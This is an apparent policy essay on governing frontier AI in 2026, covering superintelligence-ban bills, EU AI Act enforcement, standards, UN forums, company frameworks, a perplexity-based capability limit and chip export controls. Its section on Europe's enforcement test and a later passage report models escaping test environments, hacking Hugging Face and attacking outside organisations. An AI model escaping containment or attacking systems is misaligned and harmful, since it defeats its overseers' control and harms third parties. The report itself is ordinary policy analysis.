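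China regulates release more strictly than any of these. Under interim measures from 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Regulators can order corrections or suspend the service. But the assessment concentrates on unlawful and politically forbidden content, and the measures exempt models that companies don't offer to the public. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitor AI risks but gives developers few specific duties. China has planned a comprehensive AI law for years without passing one. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

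Frameworks, incident reports and audits give governments earlier warning of catastrophic risks and make it harder for a company to cut corners unseen. But none of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. The American laws also let each company write the framework it must follow, so a company that sets a lax standard and keeps to it has done nothing illegal. The EU goes further, since the AI Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk and the Commission can take action against a model on the market.

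### The fight over state laws in Washington

The federal government could still override the American state laws, a power known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding and called for a federal law to replace state rules. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

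States have continued to regulate AI. Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the order, and New York was registering developers by November 2026. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Meanwhile, Congress had struggled to agree on even modest rules.

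Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different laws. They also argue that a federal regulator could address catastrophic risk using intelligence reports and coordinate with export controls, neither of which a state like Illinois can do. A good federal law would probably be better than three state laws. But if Congress preempts the state laws without replacing them, it will remove most of the binding American rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

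### Banning superintelligence in one country

Two bills introduced or unveiled in September 2026 would go much further and take the decision to build away from the company.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Developers would then have to file plans with the department before starting work and get its approval before release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill's sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

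Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is surprisingly broad, because a system that only matches human performance would not normally count as superintelligence. Companies might reasonably argue that a permanent ban based on this definition would outlaw products they already sell or expect to sell soon.

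Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. ABC News says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, called for a more measured approach.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour news site LabourList, had already argued for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and creating a regulatory regime to enforce the ban. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a global agreement, as Stan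 (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

The UK government declined to back the bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Without government support, the bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills from individual members very rarely do.

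ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the most detailed published attempt to write a national ban. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Individuals who build one, or recklessly risk doing so, would face up to life in prison. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

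The draft also regulates steps towards superintelligence, because prosecutors cannot wait until one exists to act. Government-designated chip providers would have to record who uses their computing power and for what. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or design dangerous technology. Intentionally improving one of these abilities could count as the main offence.

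The draft also bans automated AI research, but only where the AI sets the aims or methods without a person approving them in advance at each material stage. A company could comply by keeping people involved, though this would slow its research somewhat. The rule on cyberattack ability would be harder to follow, since a model that gets better at writing and repairing software may well get better at breaking into it.

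The two bills and the existing laws divide the decisions quite differently.

| Law or bill | Who decides whether to train a model | Who decides whether to release it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company | The company, though the Commission can seek the model's withdrawal |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | The company | The company |
| China's 2023 measures | The company | Regulators, for most chatbots offered to the Chinese public |
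| Sanders and Casar's bill, after the pause | The company, once it has filed a plan; superintelligence is illegal | The new federal department |
| ControlAI's draft for Britain | The company, with prescribed precautions; superintelligence is illegal | The company; superintelligence is illegal |

The effect of a ban depends heavily on which country adopts it. An American ban, if it worked, would stop most of the leading developers at once. Estimates by Scher and colleagues and by Finke suggest that a Chinese company would then need six or seven months to catch up. The ban would cause at least that much delay, and perhaps more if Chinese companies slowed down once their American competitors had stopped. It could not prevent China, or eventually another country, from building the same system.

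A British ban would have a practical effect because it would cover Google DeepMind's work in London. But ControlAI's draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, or where someone directs or causes activity there. Google could move the forbidden projects to California, although moving the researchers would take time. In a country with no frontier developer, a ban would mainly keep out new projects and data centres and strengthen the country's negotiating position.

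Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Browne gives the better reply in a commentary: no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. If that is right, a country loses nothing of value by giving up superintelligence, whatever its rivals do. This reply won't persuade a government that thinks it could control such a system and fears that a rival will build one first. Even a government that Browne convinces would be exposed to a disaster that began abroad, which is why both bills also direct their governments to seek an international ban.

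### Whether rules spread abroad

National rules can affect foreign companies without a treaty. The best-known example is the Brussels effect, in which foreign companies and governments adopt the EU's rules. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012.

Access to the European market is much better at spreading tests and paperwork than at spreading a halt to development. A company will stay in Europe if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying. It will follow the European rule worldwide only if a separate European version would cost more than the company would save by ignoring the rule elsewhere. A requirement to test models before release meets both conditions fairly easily, because testing is cheap compared with training and the same model usually serves customers everywhere. A requirement not to build the next model could cost a company most of its future business,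 so it would leave Europe rather than comply.

There is some evidence of the effect in frontier AI. Most of the large American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sorts AI by risk, like the EU's, and puts extra duties on models trained with very large amounts of compute. Within the United States, New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's. But resemblance does not prove that one law caused another. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws existed, and legislators may instead have made an industry practice mandatory.

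There is also evidence against it. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Companies can evidently choose to keep a product out of the EU and release it elsewhere. Britain has not copied the AI Act, and the Trump administration openly opposes rules of this kind. The EU also has little power over a foreign developer that has few customers in Europe and publishes its models for anyone to download.

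In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, presented it as a pause to protect humanity. The bill would also have barred exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. A country that depends on American chips would find such an export ban harder to ignore than a European fine, but the ban is closer to a unilateral measure than to the Brussels effect.

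### Europe's first enforcement test

The EU is now finding out how far its law extends. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, external evaluation,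 and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Two American companies have thus already answered a European regulator's questions about events inside their laboratories, although no one has proved a violation.

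A fine would be harder to obtain. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers therefore think the act does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The text gives the Commission some basis for acting. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Article 2 also leaves testing "in real world conditions" outside the exemption, although a model that escapes from a closed test does not fit that phrase well. The exemption is also weaker if the model, or a close version of it, was already on sale. However, Article 55 applies to risks "at Union level", which may be why the Commission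 has asked whether the attacks hit any organisation in the EU.

If the lawyers are right, the strictest frontier AI law in force in the West does little about a model until a company is ready to sell it. A system that escapes from a laboratory could cause harm before then. The EU could fix this by amending the act, but it would still rely on companies to disclose what happened, as OpenAI and Anthropic did here.

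## The case for shared standards and non-binding agreements

When a model breaks out of a test, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did, regulators in different countries have no common way to judge how serious the escape was or how secure the test environment should have been. Supporters of shared standards would start with this problem because they think governments and companies can agree on how to test a model and report an accident well before they can agree on what to forbid.

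Some of these supporters work for the companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sets out the company's plan to write voluntary standards with other leading developers, whether or not governments help. OpenAI also wants countries to adopt compatible ways of measuring capabilities and of deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane presents such standards as an addition to mandatory law. OpenAI has an interest in this because whoever drafts the first standard is better placed to shape the law that follows.

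### What rivals can share without trust

If a rival shares a test method, a government can check it on its own country's models without trusting anything the rival says. An incident report requires a little more trust, but it could help the government prevent a repeat of the accident, and if it is false, the government has usually wasted only the effort of checking it.

Sharing can also benefit a country that gets nothing in return. In the earlier example, a country lost 6 units by adopting a safety rule and gained 4, so it would not act alone. It might lose only 1 by sharing a test that already exists. If the rival's use of the test makes a shared catastrophe less likely, and that is worth 2 to the country that shared it, that country gains overall.

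This works only while those who share information give up little by doing so. A report of a near miss can reveal a security hole or the abilities of a secret model, and a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could also serve as a guide to making them. These risks may partly explain why Qiao and colleagues found so few countries with stable arrangements for sharing near misses. Developers who stop training to meet a standard give up as much as they would under a law with the same content, so trust matters again in that case.

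Supporters also argue that standards can keep up with the technology. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change the compute threshold in SB 53, whereas the people who maintain a test can replace it once it becomes too easy for the models.

Supporters of shared standards also argue that laws and treaties depend on agreed measures. Better measures would improve both MIRI's draft, which uses compute as a stand-in for ability, and the conditional treaty, which depends on good tests. But agreed measures don't have to come first. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections until later, and the EU adopted its AI Act before the accompanying technical standards were finished.

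### How a standard comes to bind

A standard usually gains force in stages. A technical body drafts it, a law or contract refers to it, and auditors check whether companies follow it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a fairly simple example of a shared standard. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI in which an organisation adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside certifier can then inspect the system and issue a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. Certification is voluntary, but Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, counted compliance with the standard towards a legal defence.

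ISO/IEC 42001 does little about catastrophic risk. An auditor who grants a certificate, such as the one Anthropic obtained in January 2025, checks that the company has a working process for managing risk, but not whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon. A company could follow its procedures, release such a model and keep its certificate.

The European standards under the AI Act have more legal force. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft them. Their national members vote on each text, and the Commission can then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the matching requirement of the act. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method is good enough. Most companies therefore have a strong reason to adopt the standards,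 even though they are voluntary. Companies check most of the products concerned themselves, and the act requires an outside body to check the rest.

These standards mainly concern what the act calls high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. They cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and would do little about a general-purpose model that escapes from a laboratory. The standards bodies have also been slow. They missed an April 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk AI, partly because the standards weren't ready. The argument that standards can be revised quickly applies better to company tests and informal codes than to formal standards.

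The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes much further on catastrophic risk. The AI Act lets developers use such a code to show compliance until a European standard for these models exists. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, meant for the most capable models, names four risks that every signatory must examine:

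- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report on the results by the time of release. It promises not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It must also report serious incidents, with a deadline of two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

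Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that refuse must still meet the AI Act's duties. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, is therefore only partly right to call it "a highly contested and non-binding instrument" that is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The more serious weakness is that each signatory decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but has no agreed numerical limit to hold the company to.

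American law also gives standards a role. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. If a respected body agreed on a test for loss of control, those companies would have to say how they were responding to it, but they would not have to adopt it.

### The international forums

Most international work on AI safety is non-binding, and its focus on catastrophic risk has weakened since 2023. The first AI summit, at Bletchley in Britain, concentrated on the dangers of frontier models and commissioned the scientific assessment that became Bengio and colleagues' report. At the next, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below those levels. The 2025 summit in Paris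 gave more attention to investment and access, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India's summit in February 2026 emphasized economic development.

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety and security institutes in November 2024. The United States, Britain and Japan are members, but China is not. Members have jointly tested the same models to find out why their results differ, work that a common standard needs. In December 2025 they gave the network a new name that stresses measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

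The institutes have small budgets and little power to compel. According to Chatham House, the £100 million over two years that Britain promised when it announced its institute is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

China does take part in AI talks at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. Chatham House credits the UN's efforts with signalling that states are willing to talk, but warns that decisions by consensus tend to settle on whatever the least willing country will accept.

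### The Security Council session of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke to the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Altman also reminded the council that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks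 as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

These were mostly requests for measurement and reporting. Neither man asked the council for a compute cap or a halt.

British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20's main advantage over the institute network is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country could block the result. Miliband's predecessor, Yvette Cooper, had argued in a July essay that Britain was well placed to bring countries together, but she expected less from Washington, as The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* notes.

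The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology blocs that force other countries to take sides, and called for more open-source models.

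The American refusal may leave some room for standards, because a common test does not need a new global body. On 29 September, less than a week after the session, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, an American standard could become legally binding without any foreign government's agreement, and other countries would have to decide whether to align their own tests with it.

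### Many bodies instead of one

In 2023 Altman and two colleagues suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), many specialists had stopped looking for a single institution and expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, with a framework treaty, a scientific panel, several funds, and coalitions of cities and banks.

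The Carnegie Endowment thinks this arrangement of separate bodies suits AI partly because the tasks differ so much. A body that explains the science to governments needs different members and skills from one that deals with military AI. Membership can also vary, so a small group can move ahead where the whole UN would get stuck. The bodies can start work without a treaty, which would be impossible to negotiate on many AI issues in the near future. States would begin with non-binding declarations and norms, and institutions would gradually build these into their work.

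Some campaigners for a firmer agreement accept a similar sequence. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* reports that a 2025 open letter called for "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. The letter's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer.

The Carnegie paper's forecast has held up well. Governments have since added the institute network, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, and none of them directs the others. The paper also acknowledges that overlapping bodies leave gaps and duplicate work, and that a state unhappy with one forum can go to another or set up its own.

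Gaps in coverage are more dangerous in AI than in climate policy. When one country stays out of a climate agreement, the other countries' emissions cuts still reduce warming roughly in proportion to their size, but one capable developer outside a limit on superintelligence may cause the disaster that the limit is meant to prevent. A patchwork of standards and agreements can be useful for testing and incident reports, where partial coverage brings partial benefits, but is much less suitable for enforcing a halt.

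### What companies have held back

Leading developers already have written policies on when to withhold a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks whether models can assist with biological and chemical threats, carry out cyberattacks or improve AI itself. For each ability, the company sets a threshold of serious danger and promises not to deploy a model that crosses it until safeguards are good enough. According to Lehane, the policy also requires OpenAI to slow or stop work on a system it cannot safeguard. For its Astra model, the company also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before most employees can use it.

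These policies have had some effect. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, but gave selected organisations access so they could fix the weaknesses in their own. More often, the policies change how a company releases a model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

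OpenAI's pause appears to conflict with the statement from Sanders's office that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promises, although OpenAI chose what to pause and for how long. At the Security Council, Altman and Amodei both said they would slow down if safety required it, but their companies had released new models in the previous week, soon after calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". The releases do not show that either company broke its policy, because each judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

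The policies also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A careful company that expects this has good reason to want a limit its rivals share.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a limit in an OpenAI post on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the two principles Constantin describes, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer should pass each threshold only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

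The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To score the result, they give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the loss and the perplexity are

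loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*  and  perplexity = *e*^loss.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on the grounds that most of what developers do with a model harnesses intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, acknowledges that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company also cannot get around a perplexity limit by finding a more efficient algorithm, as it can with a compute cap. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,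 makes much the same point in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that developers can game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

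The evidence for the first objection is strong. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that OpenAI's published scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models. The scores may look flat partly because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, which affects the measurement.

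That change also shows how a developer could game the number. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 100 characters is 60. If the developer divides the passage into 30 tokens, the loss per token is 2 and the perplexity is about 7.4. If it uses 20 longer tokens, the loss per token is 3 and the perplexity is about 20, so the model looks much weaker even though it predicts the passage equally well. An agreement could fix this by scoring every model per character on the same text. It would be harder to stop a company from moving some of its pretraining into a later stage and renaming it.

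Kaplan worries that a limit could shift effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the time to find better training methods. Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half, and probably by less, because companies would put more effort into methods the limit didn't cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

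These objections are mostly reasons not to use perplexity alone, because halving the speed of progress would still be valuable if researchers used the extra time to make AI safer. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, combines loss with other measurements, and each company could adopt the limits individually. But the proposal lacks other terms that an agreement would need. Constantin says that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

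The exchange got two competitors to publish figures they had kept secret. Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's scores would give rivals a clearer view of its position, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. They did this within two weeks, without a treaty or a regulator's order, but neither company has yet agreed to stop at any particular number.

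## The case for keeping a lead and acting alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each have reason to worry that a rival will keep developing AI if they stop. Many people in Washington have the same worry about China, and conclude that the United States should stay ahead and rely on its own power. Three arguments support this conclusion. The first is that a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their word. The second is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. The third, which doesn't require any country to have a lead, is that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to disable each other's projects.

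### Limits that bind only the honest

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that countries cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is under threat. They expect a binding limit to slow the United States while authoritarian governments ignore it and catch up or pull ahead. They think American leadership protects the world better than a treaty would, although they call international dialogue on AI safety wise.

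They also doubt that anyone could enforce a limit. Nuclear inspectors look for materials that are scarce, bulky or expensive, but inspectors checking an AI agreement would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to give a rival. Even within one country, people disagree about how an "aligned" model should behave.

This is a strong objection to a treaty without inspections, or to one that tries to define good behaviour for AI. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, which mostly limits chips and training compute. McBride and Thierer expect the cost of training to fall quickly, which would eventually undermine such limits. But frontier training still needs huge numbers of chips made in very few factories, and export controls depend on the same scarcity.

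The argument also depends on which danger a reader fears most. American leadership may protect against a hostile government with better AI, but not against an American company losing control of its own AI. In January 2025, McBride and Thierer thought AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but later that year several developers were worried enough about biological weapons to add safeguards.

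### A lead as time to be careful

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the clearest version of the second argument to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He said that if the United States and China are level, both will keep racing to develop AI because it has so much economic and military value. Opponents of American safety laws can then say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down, and Amodei thinks they are right. But with a two-year lead, he argued, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

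A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, and having that time is part of the reason to want a lead. Amodei therefore prefers export controls, which can widen the gap without speeding up work at home. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

The plan also needs a much longer lead than the United States has. In Amodei's example, six months of caution leaves the country 18 months ahead. If the lead is seven months, as Finke estimates, the same six months would leave it one month ahead.

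Amodei told ChinaTalk that treaties might make AI about 10% safer and that governments should take that 10%, but that two rival powers would pause only if they saw very strong evidence of danger. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Other countries could join once they met its standards. Amodei's argument could still be right even though his company, Anthropic, would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

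### How export controls work

Export controls work on AI because a few companies dominate crucial steps in making AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The most advanced chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. A government with influence over one of these companies can hold up every later step in production.

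The United States has influence over all of them. It can regulate Nvidia directly, and its foreign direct product rule extends American controls to many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, including chips that have never been in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system. It sets technical thresholds, and a company that wants to send a chip that exceeds them to a restricted country must apply for a licence. BIS can grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. It also controls some end uses, so a seller that knows a customer will use a product for a restricted purpose needs a licence even if the product could otherwise go to that country without one.

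Controls on chipmaking equipment have longer-lasting effects than controls on chips. As Amodei pointed out, a company with enough chips can train one model after another. A country that can make its own chips no longer needs the supplier.

### How they fail

Chip designers can design around a technical threshold. The 2022 US export controls restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it to China until the United States closed the loophole in 2023. By then, engineers had found ways to train models despite the slower connections.

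Smuggling is another problem for export controls. Amodei, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, said DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, including roughly 10,000 H100s that must have reached it through smuggling or a shell company. He argued that controls were never likely to stop purchases on this scale, but that they have a better chance of stopping a Chinese company from getting a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide.

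*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists four ways Chinese companies can get American computing power: buying chips that the rules allow, renting chips abroad through the cloud, smuggling chips through other countries, or making their own with American chipmaking technology. They can also copy some of an American model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation, which chip controls don't directly prevent.

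Controls also give the target a reason to develop substitutes. Nvidia argues that refusing to sell to China creates customers for the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. The disagreement is largely about timing. If the dangerous period is the next few years, delaying a rival is very useful even if it later becomes self-sufficient. If AI develops more slowly, the controls may create a competitor the United States can no longer restrain.

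### American policy in 2026

US policy moved in both directions in 2026. In January the government eased its export rules on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, and began reviewing applications case by case. China could receive no more than half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States, a laboratory headquartered in the US had to check each shipment, and buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. The US government would take 25%. By the May summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

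Beijing then became the main obstacle. It had already shut out the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after opening a security investigation in 2025, and DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei chips in April 2026, according to *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

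Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether the halt was permanent.

The United States tightened its own rules that same week. BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. (The announcement calls AI "super intelligence", as US official texts now do.) The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

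- An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American companies there are exempt.
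- Factories that make or package chips for unapproved designers have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls.
- BIS formally scrapped most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. Its controls on exporting the weights of some AI models are gone too.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and about 760 H200s reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need about four months for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller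 amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers, although combining them for one large training run would be hard.

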